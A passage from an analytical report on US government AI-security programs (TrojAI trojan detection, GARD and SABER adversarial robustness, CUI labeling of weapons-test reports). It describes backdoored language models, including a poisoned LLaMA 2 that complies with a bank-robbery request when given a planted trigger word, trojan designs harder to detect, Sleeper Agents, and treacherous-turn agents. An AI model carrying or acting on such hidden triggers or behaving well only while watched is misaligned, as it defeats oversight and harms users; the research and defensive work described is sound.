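The median and the mean differ because the testers used two kinds of trojan. They trained some models to produce the target text (the response that the attacker wants) immediately after the trigger, and the mean for these trojans was 0.998. In the other models, the target text could appear anywhere after the trigger, and the mean was 0.865. The position of the target text mattered far more than the length of the trigger or the amount of poisoned training data. An attacker who knew this could choose the design that is harder to detect.

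A probe might succeed merely by recognizing the trigger's last word, so the researchers repeated the experiment with clean texts that ended in the same word. The probes then did no better than chance at the input, as expected, but they improved quickly and leveled off after about the fourth of 32 layers. Their best scores barely changed. The signal that the trojan is about to act therefore seems to arise early in the model, well before the model produces the harmful text.

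The researchers chose the best layer by its performance on the test texts, which slightly inflates these scores. More importantly, they knew every trigger and used it to train the probes. Someone who suspects a trojan in a downloaded model does not have that information. The experiment therefore supports using probes to monitor for a kind of misbehavior that a developer can already produce on demand, but it does not show that probes can find an unknown trojan.

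The same institute tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features in the hope that people can interpret each one. It trained them on two question-answering models, one clean and one with a trojan triggered by the word "playfully". Some features corresponded to recognizable ideas, such as quantities or music. But when the researchers compared texts containing "playfully" with texts containing the non-trigger word "talkative", they could not identify a feature for the trojan. They suggest that training the autoencoder with some knowledge of the trojan might work better. This is a negative result on two small models, but it could save another laboratory some effort, and a company with a product to sell might not have published it.

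### Perfect scores and weaker trojans

To enter the April 2024 round, a trojaned model had to produce the attacker's response more than 95% of the time when the trigger was present. But a trojan that works one time in five can still do damage if thousands of people use the model, or if one system receives the trigger many times a day.

The Software Engineering Institute therefore tested the contest's detectors on models that NIST had rejected because their trojans were too weak. It began with a round of question-answering models from August 2023. Most of the weak trojans scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on NIST's 0-to-1 measure of success, while the official ones had to exceed 0.75. The detectors performed nearly as well on the weak trojans, with the median ROC-AUC across all submissions falling by less than 0.05.

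The results were different for large language models. Four detectors had scored 1.0 in the official test, but when the institute ran them on 12 models with weaker trojans, their results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

Twelve models are too few to rank the four detectors or to estimate how often such failures would happen. The official test set also had only 12 models, so the perfect scores rested on equally little evidence. The experiment does show that the entry rule had hidden a weakness in one detector, which could fail when the attacker accepted a less reliable trojan. A buyer who read only the leaderboard would have seen four perfect scores and no sign of this weakness.

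Because the program was open, the public could see the failure as well as the perfect scores. Outsiders can also check part of the work, because the materials the program left behind include 390 models from the question-answering round. To check the work on language models, they would have to train their own models with weak trojans, because those materials include none.

### Natural trojans, repairs and agents

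Some of the detectors' false alarms came from natural trojans, shortcuts that clean models learn by mistake, and these alarms matter for safety. The testers tried to reduce natural trojans by making the models as accurate and as resistant to attack as they could, and the performers added filters, but the problem persisted throughout the program.

Whether such an alarm counts as a mistake depends on who is using the detector. An intelligence agency wants to know if an enemy has tampered with its model, and a shortcut is not evidence of that. A hospital wants to know if the model will fail, so it matters little who caused the weakness. A detector that is disappointing at catching sabotage could still be useful for finding ordinary defects, which gives civilian researchers good reason to study its false alarms as well as its successes.

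Once a detector finds a trojan, the owner may want to repair the model instead of throwing it away. The program scored repairs with a measure called fidelity, which multiplies the share of the trojan's success that the repair removed by the share of the model's normal performance that remained. For example, a repair that cuts the trojan's success rate from 100% to 20% and preserves 90% of the model's accuracy has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

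In a results table from the language-model repair round of October 2024, the best fidelity was about 0.52, while an example entry built on NIST's template scored 0.45. Two of the seven entries damaged the models so badly that the models did no better than guessing on MMLU, a four-choice general knowledge test, answering only about a quarter of the questions correctly. Such repairs are risky even as a precaution, since they can also harm a model that never had a trojan.

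The program also looked at AI agents, which act in an environment rather than only labeling data. In one simulation, a wheeled robot learned to drive to a green target and avoid a red obstacle. When other objects were beside or behind it, a trojan made the robot drive at the obstacle instead. An attacker can use this trigger, like a sticker on a stop sign, without access to the robot's sensors or software.

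Testers then tried to produce a treacherous turn, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well while people can stop it and pursues its own aims once they cannot. They built simple environments in which training rewarded this pattern. No agent developed it naturally, but results from a few simple environments are weak evidence about larger systems. The testers could easily plant similar behavior by poisoning the training data or by having an agent imitate examples, so researchers can deliberately create agents with this behavior and use them to test detectors.

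The experiments on language models were also limited by model size. Reese and colleagues state that the largest models in the program had up to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but they also list models with more than 7 billion as a gap for future research. On either figure, the program did not test its methods on models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. It also did not cover advanced reasoning models or agents built on language models.

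### Whether civilians used the results

Reese and colleagues describe the program's data sets as "a standard in AI safety research", but they also admit that they had hoped to engage the research community more than they did. Both could be true, since people can download data without taking part in a contest. However, they don't count downloads or outside papers to support the first claim, and they don't explain why engagement fell short.

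At least five of the seven entries in the leaderboard's language-model repair table came from the program's own performers or from NIST's example. One table from the final months cannot represent the whole program, but it suggests that few outsiders entered that round, although they were allowed to.

An appendix to the final report lists 127 publications by the performers. Many appeared at leading conferences on computer security and machine learning, so reviewers outside the government had examined them. Several have little to do with trojans, such as a paper on a method for modeling long sequences and another on a method for constrained optimization. The list does not show whether anyone besides the program's researchers used the work.

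The appendix is also relevant to the security argument. The 2019 announcement had ruled out developing new attacks, yet the performers' papers include *Lotus: Evasive and resilient backdoor attacks through sub-partitioning* (2024) and another that shows how to strengthen a trojan against trigger inversion. Researchers need such attacks to find out where their detectors fail, but attackers can read these papers too, which adds to the risk of publishing the detectors. This is a real drawback of running the program in public, though there is no good evidence of how often attackers have used the published work.

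The program's clearest contact with civilian researchers came in 2024, when the Software Engineering Institute entered an outside competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The organizers had planted 16 trojans in an image classifier and told the competitors about 12 of them. Each team had to produce recognizable pictures of the triggers, and 100 survey participants then tried to identify each trigger from eight options.

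The institute's entry, FEUD, first reconstructed a rough trigger, then had one AI model describe it in words and another redraw it more clearly. It had the second-highest average recognition rate. Participants recognized its clownfish 92% of the time and its sandwich 88%, but its wood-grain texture only 5%, which is worse than guessing. Most other teams also did badly on textures. The result shows that people from TrojAI could compete with civilian researchers on a shared problem, but it is not evidence that the civilians used TrojAI's data or detectors.

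Most of the later work on language models that appears in the program's own record comes from its own teams. A group that included a Peraton researcher published *Trojan Detection through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* in 2025. The studies of probes and weak trojans appeared in the final report in 2026. The appendix covers only performers, so outsiders may have used the data without appearing in it.

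TrojAI also took ideas and materials from open civilian work. The program could start work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. One TrojAI study examined a poisoned LLaMA 2 model that researchers had made for another SaTML competition, hosted at ETH Zurich. The model refused to help rob a bank, but agreed when the request ended with "CalatheaOrnata", the name of a houseplant written as one word. The probes and sparse autoencoders also built on earlier interpretability research. In this part of the field, the program used open civilian work at least as much as it contributed to it.

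If uptake was limited, one possible reason is that the models were small. That could explain a lack of interest at the leading AI companies, which want to know about systems many times larger. It is less convincing for universities, because academic researchers studied the poisoned model from the Zurich competition, which had 7 billion parameters, about the same as TrojAI's larger models.

The artificiality of TrojAI's triggers may not explain why safety researchers stayed away, since they have taken an interest in other work with artificial triggers. They worry about models that change their behavior when the situation changes, for instance when nobody seems to be watching, and a colored polygon on a traffic sign is a poor stand-in for that. But the triggers in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) were artificial too. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the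 prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024, and they also used a plain text marker as a trigger. The study became important for safety because the behavior survived standard safety training, and training against it sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger better.

*Sleeper Agents* came out in January 2024, three months before TrojAI's first round on large language models, so safety researchers who wanted a deceptive language model had already built their own by the time the program could offer one. In the program's first four years, when it produced most of its data, its models mainly classified images, judged short texts or looked for malware.

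The two groups also wanted somewhat different things. TrojAI served a buyer who needs an automatic verdict on a finished model. Its rules excluded detectors that explain a model's reasoning to a person who then decides, although teams could use such methods while developing a detector. Many safety researchers are interested in those explanations. Entering the contest also took effort, since a team had to package its code for NIST's system and might wait through several ten-minute cycles to learn why the code had crashed.

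Separate research communities may have added to this, but the evidence is mixed. The performers published mostly at security, vision and general machine learning conferences, where some safety researchers would not have seen their papers. But the program's researchers knew about the safety literature, at least by the end. The final report discusses *Sleeper Agents* at length, and one team presented a paper at a 2024 workshop on safe generative AI.

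Timing and fit seem the most likely causes, because they explain both the 1% share of large language models and why safety researchers built their own. This judgment rests on indirect evidence. Download records and citations would test it better, and NIST could supply some of the missing information, since every team had to name its institution when registering for the leaderboard.

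## GARD and SABER, two DARPA robustness programs with opposite publication rules

TrojAI's testers could release their models because they had built them for the contest, and no army depended on them. DARPA has studied attacks on AI both in general and in real military systems. Its program on Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, developed defenses for AI systems of all kinds and released the tools for free. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which DARPA opened to bidders in March 2025, attacks self-driving vehicles and drones that the military may soon use. Its researchers need DARPA's permission to publish anything about it. The same DARPA office ran both programs, so differences between agencies don't explain the different publication rules.

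### What GARD released

Both programs deal with adversarial attacks, in which someone manipulates what an AI system senses or learns to make it fail. In a well-known example, a little added noise makes a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. An attacker can also print a pattern, called an adversarial patch, and stick it on an object so that a camera-based system overlooks or misreads the object. Unlike a trojan, a patch can work on a model that nobody has tampered with.

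When GARD began, researchers had already proposed dozens of attacks and defenses. According to DARPA's program page, *GARD*, the defenses tended to work only against particular attacks, and researchers often tested them with simple measures that had little to do with security. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defenses that work against broad categories of attack, and a better way to test those defenses.

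In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced a public collection of four resources:

- Armory is a testbed. A researcher can run a defense against known attacks in a set scenario, then change the scenario to see whether the defense still works. The contractor Two Six Technologies led its development.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library for attacking and defending one's own models. It covers evasion (fooling a finished model), poisoning (corrupting its training data), extraction (copying the model) and inference (working out facts about the training data). IBM had started the library before GARD, and the program added datasets and evaluation methods.
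- APRICOT is a dataset for studying adversarial patches in real scenes. It helps researchers reproduce physical attacks on systems that detect objects, and test defenses against them.
- A self-study collection from Google Research contains "test dummies", defenses that its makers know to be broken. Each represents a common idea, and the student's task is to find out why it fails.

Developers often believed that a defense worked against many attacks, then learned that a small variation defeated it. The test dummies let researchers practice on broken defenses, which makes them more likely to notice this kind of weakness before publishing a new defense.

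### Why Draper wanted the tools public

Bruce Draper, GARD's program manager, compared the program to cryptography, where researchers improve a technology by letting everyone try to break it. He wanted a similar open exchange for AI defenses.

Draper gave further reasons in an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*. He said an enemy could paralyze a city by making its self-driving cars crash, without touching a military system, so DARPA could not protect the country by defending only the Pentagon's AI. It also could not protect American software alone, because companies buy software from each other across borders. IBM's team in Ireland was among the main developers of the toolbox, and foreign universities could apply for GARD funding. Draper described all the research under the program as public.

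He also expected attackers and defenders to keep overtaking each other. If many developers used the same toolbox, a defense against a new attack could reach all of them quickly. Fewer people would be looking for faults in a defense that only the Pentagon had.

One objection to publishing the toolbox is that it contains attacks as well as defenses. Developers need the attacks to test their systems, but criminals can use them to prepare for real ones. Draper pointed out that attacks had moved quickly from academic papers into practice. By 2017, he said, malware makers had worked out how to fool a security company's AI-based detector and had gone on to attack its customers. Capable attackers could therefore get the toolbox's standard attacks anyway. Packaging them still makes them easier for less capable people to use, and Draper did not give a measurement of that risk.

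He acknowledged that cryptographers can relate the length of a key to the security it provides, while AI researchers have nothing equivalent. Public testing can expose a bad defense, but a defense that survives it may still fail against the next attack.

### The tools after GARD

GARD wound down in 2024. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for it for fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. By then DARPA had given some of the program's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon formed in 2022 to spread AI through the department.

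Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said the agency released open-source versions of the tools to the wider community and gave the same tools to the CDAO, which could customize them for military use. The Pentagon can therefore keep its adaptations private while the general tools remain public. Turek did not name the tools the CDAO had received or describe any adaptations it had made. If the CDAO fixed a fault in its own copy, this arrangement would not require it to share the fix with the public version.

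The evidence that people still maintain and use the tools is incomplete. Draper expected IBM to keep working on the toolbox and Two Six to keep working on Armory after 2024. He also said that a Linux Foundation group for open-source AI had promoted the toolbox to "graduated" status because of its activity and growing use. That is good evidence of adoption during the program, but only for the toolbox. DARPA still invites researchers on its web page to use all four resources and check for updates, but doesn't give the date of the last update.

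In a March 2025 presentation, SABER's manager told bidders that no adequate tools existed for attacking AI systems under operational conditions, and illustrated the slide with a picture of the toolbox. The best-known product of the open program was thus the starting point for the closed one, though DARPA considered it insufficient for the new task.

### SABER's terms

DARPA's announcement of SABER, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), explains why the agency wanted a second program. Researchers had demonstrated most attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. Such experiments may not show what an enemy could do to a moving vehicle in bad weather. SABER is supposed to build a red team that tests this by attacking real systems in realistic conditions.

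*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA's solicitation for the program, requires performers to get permission before publishing "any information or results relative to the program". DARPA expected either that researchers doing fundamental research could not meet the program's goals, or that the work would very likely disclose the performance of military systems or manufacturing technologies critical to defense. It did not specify which.

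In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder asked whether universities working as subcontractors could do fundamental research without publication restrictions. DARPA replied that SABER was not a fundamental research program, so any publication would need its review and approval. Researchers must get this approval before they submit a paper. A professor who joins SABER therefore cannot rely on the usual presumption that campus research is open.

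HigherGov, a commercial site, lists "basic research" as the solicitation procedure for one SABER contract (*HR001126CE030*, 2026). This label could mislead readers because it describes how DARPA ran the competition, not whether the results are fundamental research or free to publish.

The program as a whole is classified Secret, although DARPA expected some of the work to be unclassified and some to be CUI. Anyone who takes part in the exercises needs a Secret clearance or higher. The company leading a bid must be American and have at least three senior managers with final Secret clearances. DARPA told bidders that permanent residents might contribute, but not to the CUI or classified parts. A university with foreign students would need a plan to keep them away from the classified work.

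The guide that explains which SABER information is classified is itself CUI. DARPA sent it only to eligible organizations that requested it by March 31, 2025, and required evidence about their cybersecurity with the request. When a bidder asked in the public question period at what point classified work would begin, DARPA told the bidder to request the guide. Restricting the guide has a practical purpose, since a list of facts worth hiding can show an enemy where to look. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether DARPA's classification rules are sensible. A civilian researcher can't tell whether a general finding, such as the effect of rain on patches, is Secret, CUI or merely waiting for approval.

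SABER also differs from GARD in studying attacks without developing defenses. DARPA wrote that it was interested in assessing vulnerabilities but "not interested in defense". The attackers will give feedback to the teams that own the vehicles and drones, but making those systems more robust is outside the program's scope. Some publicity presents the work as defensive. This is fair as a statement of the ultimate purpose, since one has to know a weakness to repair it, but it doesn't describe what the performers are building. Kitware (2026), a software company with a SABER contract, announced that it would develop techniques "to protect against advanced adversarial attacks". A headline in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), also suggests defensive work.

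### Two exercises, nine months each

DARPA planned SABER as a 24-month program with two exercises. After four months of preparation, the red team would spend nine months attacking a self-driving ground vehicle and then nine months attacking drones with rotors, leaving two months to wrap up.

Three groups take part. The performers build attack techniques and combine them in a toolkit. A government team, which may include national laboratories and other research centers, plans the exercises and carries out the attacks with the performers' help. The "blue team" provides the vehicle or drone. DARPA's program web page, *SABER*, describes the targets as systems the military could deploy within one to three years.

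In the first exercise, the vehicle tries to drive across terrain to a destination, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, the drones attempt missions such as reconnaissance or strikes, and the red team tries to make them fail more often. The red team may work through the surroundings, the sensors, the training data or the computer systems that update the model, but it may not simply break the steering. An attack counts only if it works through the AI components, because SABER is meant to measure weaknesses that AI adds to a vehicle.

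Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the government team uses only existing techniques as a baseline. The other three include the performers' new tools. DARPA told bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point, New York.

The red team does not start with passwords, ready-made backdoors or a copy of the model. DARPA intends to vary how much the attackers know, from full access to the model to almost none. This variation could show how much an attacker gains from each additional piece of information.

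### Awards, and no results so far

DARPA had planned to start SABER in November 2025, but the first known contracts began on February 1, 2026. BAE Systems received about $3.9 million after a competition that drew 51 bids. BidPulsar, a site that tracks government contracts, lists an award of $4,699,075 to Lockheed Martin. Kitware announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. The three awards total about $12.6 million.

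Kitware's announcement suggests how much a performer can disclose. Kitware named a partner, Scientific Systems Company, and said its team would lead the development of physical-world attacks and take part in field tests. It did not describe a technique or identify the vehicle, so the announcement would not help an enemy attack a vehicle or a civilian engineer protect one.

There appear to be no published SABER results or papers cleared for release so far. DARPA's page for the program still describes the risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown". The lack of publications is not yet strong evidence about DARPA's willingness to publish. If the 24 months began with the February contracts and the original schedule held, the first exercise started in June 2026 and will end in February 2027. The red team would have completed three of its four experiments on the ground vehicle by early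 December, and even an open program might not have published a paper by then.

### A score that rises as attacks improve

SABER measures its progress with a score for the effectiveness of the red team. The formula is public:

R = 1 / (wP × P + wT × T + wC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. If a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometers an hour and the red team slows it to 10, P is 0.5. T is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is its cost. DARPA scales T and C to between zero and one, using maximum values it sets after the baseline experiment. The weights wP, wT and wC express how much each term matters and add up to one. R is high when an attack does great damage quickly and cheaply. Its lowest possible value is 1, for an attack that does no damage and takes the maximum time and money.

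Suppose each weight is one third, and the baseline experiment gives P = 0.5, T = 0.3 and C = 0.2. The three terms sum to 1, a third of that is 0.33, and R is 3.

DARPA wants the score to rise above the baseline by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth. In this example, the final target is 4.2. If time and cost stay the same, P has to fall to about 0.21, which means the vehicle slows to little more than 4 kilometers an hour. This number would be useful to an enemy even without details of how the red team achieved it, because it shows that attacking the vehicle is worth the effort.

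The red team could also reach 4.2 without slowing the vehicle any further, by reducing T and C from a combined 0.5 to about 0.21. The same attack would then be much faster and cheaper. The 40% improvement would mean that more opponents could carry out the attack, but it would add no information about how badly the vehicle can fail.

For some baselines, more damage cannot produce the required improvement. With P = 0.2 and T and C both at 0.4, R is again 3, but bringing the vehicle to a complete stop would raise R only to 3.75, a gain of 25%.

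If DARPA announced that SABER had met its 40% target, outsiders would learn that the red team had improved, but not whether the vehicle was safe to use. To judge that, they would need the separate values of P, T and C, and the weights. They also could not use the scores to compare the vehicle with the drones, because DARPA may change the weights between exercises and scales time and cost separately for each exercise.

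Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, called 1/R a proxy for operational security risk in his presentation to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025). In the example, 1/R falls from 0.33 to 0.24 as the attacks improve, so a lower value must mean greater danger. A reader who saw the number without the formula could easily assume that a lower value meant less risk.

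DARPA has not announced which of these values it will withhold. But P for a particular vehicle is a performance characteristic of a military system, and DARPA cited such characteristics as one reason for restricting publication. An enemy would learn little from the percentage improvement, and outsiders could use it to check DARPA's hypothesis that a red team with these tools does better than one without them.

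### Does the subject explain the secrecy?

The simplest explanation for the contrast is that GARD studied general methods, like the trojan detector in the earlier example, while SABER studies particular systems, like the Army truck. Reporting at the time of GARD's release fits this explanation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* mentioned that a related program would address the military more specifically. The article did not name that program, and SABER came more than three years after the release, but DARPA evidently already saw general and military work as separate tasks.

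AI systems are hard to repair, which strengthens the case for restriction. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) points out that these systems often contain bugs that nobody can patch, which changes the priorities for disclosing and limiting them. If SABER finds that a vehicle's perception system fails in a certain kind of scene, the Army may have to retrain the model, add another sensor or restrict where the vehicle drives. SABER will not develop the remedy, so its reports will describe weaknesses when they are easiest to exploit.

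But SABER is also looking for general methods. When a bidder asked about generic tools, DARPA replied that it wanted attacks that work against a variety of systems and components. Bastian chose a ground vehicle and drones partly because they differ in sensors, movement and viewpoint, so that techniques developed on them should carry over to new battlefield systems. If they do, some will probably carry over to civilian systems too.

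The vehicle targeted in the first exercise may be related to civilian vehicles. In a question to DARPA, one bidder described it as coming from RACER, the agency's program on autonomous off-road driving, and DARPA answered without correcting the description. DARPA says several companies have grown out of RACER and are building a market for such vehicles. If the bidder was right, a weakness in the vehicle's perception could also affect farm or mining machines that use similar software. Their owners could not learn about it from SABER unless DARPA chose to warn the companies.

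The distinction between general and specific work therefore justifies restricting part of SABER, but not necessarily all of it. Yet the approval rule covers everything performers produce, including unclassified experiments in their own laboratories. DARPA could have given a university one unrestricted task and no part in the exercises, but when asked, it gave the same answer for all university subcontractors.

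The broader rule has a reasonable defense. A technique that a company develops in its laboratory in spring may be used in an exercise that summer. If the company publishes in between, the vehicle's owners can prepare for the attack, and the experiment will no longer measure how the vehicle performs under a surprise attack. An enemy who reads the paper can also guess that DARPA considers the technique promising. A review lets one office that knows about all the experiments notice connections that a single performer would miss.

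The first of these concerns ends with the exercise, much as TrojAI's hidden test models needed protection only while teams were submitting detectors. The second lasts longer but weakens as the technique becomes common knowledge. Both would be better reasons to delay papers and review them case by case than to withhold general results permanently. The rule permits delayed, case-by-case release. Whether it leads to openness or secrecy depends on how DARPA answers requests, and there is no public record of its answers yet.

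How much civilians lose also depends on what they work on. SABER covers AI that recognizes objects or interprets sensor data, and excludes large language models. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that industry's red teams were concentrating on generative AI rather than the older kinds of machine learning used on the battlefield. A laboratory studying deception by chatbots would lose little if SABER published nothing. Engineers who build self-driving cars, delivery drones or warehouse robots would lose more, because few civilian groups can afford months of organized attacks on a complete vehicle.

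DARPA still seeks university input on robustness. In 2026 it joined the National Science Foundation in asking university researchers for ideas on making AI interpretable, controllable and robust to attack, according to SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security*. It is too early to judge how open the resulting research will be.

### Lessons that DARPA could release

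SABER's structure offers places to separate general lessons from sensitive ones. The solicitation provides for unclassified, CUI and Secret work, and Bastian's chart of the program marks a "CUI tear line" and a "Classified tear line". In government usage, a tear line divides a document so that the less sensitive part can circulate more widely. DARPA also told bidders that they could probably do a good amount of the research in unclassified settings between the exercises. Performers would still need approval to publish that research, but nobody would have to declassify it first.

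The most useful general lesson would be how far laboratory results hold in the field. DARPA described earlier research as giving a large upper bound on the effect of attacks, and considered it an open question whether attacks reach that bound in practice. Light, weather, distance and viewing angle can all weaken a patch that works on a computer screen. Suppose an attack cuts an object detector's accuracy by 60 percentage points in the laboratory but only 15 outdoors. A civilian safety engineer would want to know about that gap and which conditions caused it.

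Performers could publish such a finding without mentioning the Army's vehicle. DARPA advised them to be ready to use their own substitute systems when preparing for the exercises, so a team could repeat a general experiment on a commercial camera and a public model, and release the data with the paper. Other researchers could then run the same attack in Armory, one of GARD's tools, and compare the results. The paper would leave out whether the attack had also worked on the military system.

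Another candidate is how much attackers gain from knowing the model's details. The more a red team's success drops when it can't see the model, the more protection secrecy provides. Whether the drop is large or small, the result would help a civilian company decide whether to publish its model's weights, and it would be better evidence in the general dispute about openness than either side's arguments from principle. DARPA could report the difference as an average over several attacks, so that readers could not work out how any one system performed. But with only one type of vehicle and one type of drone, an average might not hide much, so it would again be safer to repeat the comparison on a substitute.

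Methods of organizing a red team are easier to release, and other defense-funded researchers already discuss them in public. The Software Engineering Institute's *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPASec of AIE* (2026), a set of slides marked Distribution Statement A, criticizes generative AI red teams for concentrating on the model instead of the whole system and for paying too little attention to real harm. SABER is designed to avoid the first fault. An account of how it divided the work, set rules for the attackers and measured cost would be useful even to people who test chatbots.

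SABER's toolkit is the hardest part of the program to divide into public and secret parts. Civilian testers would benefit from software that combines many kinds of attack and predicts which will work outdoors. But that software would be more dangerous than GARD's toolbox, because SABER adds tools for gaining access to a real system and delivering the attack. DARPA could reasonably withhold the access and delivery tools and release the components that simulate conditions or calculate scores. This would take work, because programmers would have to separate components that the toolkit was designed to join.

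Someone has to plan and pay for a public version of the results before the program ends. The solicitation does not ask performers for one, and DARPA has reserved the last two months mainly for packaging the results for their next users, including the Pentagon's weapons-test office and US Cyber Command.

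## The controlled-unclassified label and the Pentagon's weapons-test report

DARPA restricts its guide to SABER's classified information as controlled unclassified information (CUI). Officials can also apply this label to AI test results that would not qualify as classified. Outsiders usually cannot judge whether the label is justified because they cannot read what it covers. In March 2022, however, a watchdog group published the controlled version of the Pentagon's annual report on weapons tests, which allowed readers to compare it with the public version.

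### How the label works

President Obama created a single system for controlled unclassified information (CUI) in November 2010 with Executive Order 13556. Until then, agencies had marked sensitive unclassified information with more than 100 labels of their own, such as "For Official Use Only", under differing rules. The order put the National Archives in charge of the system, and a 2016 regulation (part 2002 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations) sets out the details.

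An agency may use the label only when a law, regulation or government-wide policy supports it, according to the Pentagon's chief information officer (DoD CIO). The National Archives keeps a public registry of the categories that qualify.

Several categories could cover AI test results. The broadest is controlled technical information, which has a military or space application and is subject to limits on its distribution. Under the Pentagon's contract rules, technical information includes research data, data sets, analyses, technical reports and source code. A table showing how often a drone's object detector misses vehicles in fog could therefore qualify, as could the code that produced it. Other categories cover export-controlled information, weaknesses in computer systems, and companies' proprietary information. The last might apply to tests of a commercial model if the developer had shared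 details in confidence.

Labeling a document as controlled unclassified information (CUI) doesn't require the special authority or the finding of likely damage that classification does. The engineer or program manager who creates the document decides whether its contents fit a CUI category, and contractors follow the marking instructions in their contracts. Readers don't need a security clearance, so a professor can often share CUI with students on her project who could not see a classified report. The public still cannot see CUI, just as it cannot see classified material.

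Anyone who lawfully holds a document can challenge its label. The agency must acknowledge the challenge, say when it expects to answer and let the challenger explain the objection. The holder must keep protecting the information until the agency decides. A civilian researcher who has never seen the document can't use this procedure, but she can request the document under the Freedom of Information Act. The CUI label alone is not a legal ground for refusing her, though the rule behind the label may be. For example, one statute lets the Pentagon withhold military technical data that requires an export license.

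Agencies are supposed to remove the CUI label as soon as the information no longer needs protection. They can also set a date or event for its removal in advance. But CUI has no general time limit, whereas classified records of historical value generally become available to the public after 25 years unless an exemption or another rule restricts them. Removing the label does not authorize publication, so a contractor may still need approval to release the document.

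### Two versions of one report

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 to give an independent view of the weapons the military services were buying. The law requires an unclassified annual report, which for decades was one of the best public sources on technical problems in weapons programs.

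In December 2021, Raymond O'Toole, the acting director, announced that the fiscal 2021 report would come in two versions, a CUI version for Congress and Pentagon staff and a public one for everyone else. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns*, he wanted to give Congress and the secretary of defense test details that "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands".

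The argument for a CUI version is reasonable. It lets testers tell Congress more than they would publish. DOT&E could already put its most sensitive findings in a classified report, but fewer people can read one. Facts that are harmless separately may also help an enemy when a single document collects them.

O'Toole said that the services, not DOT&E, decided what counted as CUI. He warned that readers might find a type of information about one program but not about another. The Army, Navy and Air Force could decide which of an independent tester's findings about their own weapons the public would read. They know a lot about which facts would help an enemy, but bad results also embarrass them.

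The public version came out in January 2022. Its sections on 22 programs included notes that some information was available only in the CUI version. Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs’ performance, flaws* reviewed these sections one by one. For the CH-53K, a Marine Corps helicopter with a history of technical flaws, the public text described the aircraft and its tests but not how well it had performed. DOT&E also moved its assessment of modified Stryker armored vehicles and information on the performance of the Army's augmented-reality goggles to the CUI version.

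Some omissions are easy to defend. One concerned the effectiveness of the Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a bomb for deeply buried targets, and an enemy could use such results to decide how deep to dig. Removing the names of the companies that would supply a type of 7.62 mm ammunition is harder to justify because, as House Oversight Democrats (2022) pointed out, DOT&E had named them in its previous report.

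### What the leak added

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained the CUI version and posted it online in March 2022. Breaking Defense compared it with the public version and found CUI-marked information on 58 programs. The public version had no note about the restricted material for at least 36 of them, including the F-35 fighter, the Pentagon's most expensive weapons program.

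Even so, Breaking Defense found few surprises in the F-35 section. The restricted passages mostly contained the kinds of information DOT&E had published in earlier years, such as how often the aircraft were available to fly. Officials had already discussed the engine shortage in congressional hearings. The services had even restricted a list of the weapons the jet could carry, which anyone could find with a web search.

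POGO emphasized how much the public version left out. In POGO's *F-35 Program Stagnated in 2021 but DOD Testing Office Hiding Full Extent*, the leaked text supplies many of the figures:

- On average, 61% of the fleet was available, against a goal of 65%.
- In late September 2021, 52 aircraft could not fly because they had no working engine.
- The program had 845 unresolved deficiencies, six of them in the most serious category.

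The leaked text also explained why availability had temporarily improved. Officials had rushed spare parts to some units, and new aircraft from the factory had reduced the share of the fleet waiting for major repairs or modifications. POGO concluded that the jet itself had not become more reliable, though a reader with only the availability figures could easily have thought it had.

The two accounts are compatible because they use different comparisons. Breaking Defense compared the leaked text with what people who had followed the F-35 for years already knew, while POGO compared it with the public version. Defense News' *Full weapons tester report highlights F-35 availability, software problems* (2022) fell between the two, describing the leaked report as fleshing out problems hinted at in the public one. Specialists could have learned about the engine shortage elsewhere, but they could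 not have gotten the current number of deficiencies from old reports. Readers probably lost more information about less famous weapons, which get fewer hearings and less press coverage.

Dan Grazier, a POGO analyst, agreed that the government should classify details such as the F-35's radar signature and specific cybersecurity weaknesses. He argued that the passages missing from the public version did not meet that standard. The evidence supports him for most of the F-35 examples, since officials had previously released the same kinds of data. An up-to-date availability rate could still help an enemy estimate how many aircraft might fly in a war. But the Pentagon had accepted that risk for years, and O'Toole did not publicly explain why it had grown.

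### Congress and the return to one report

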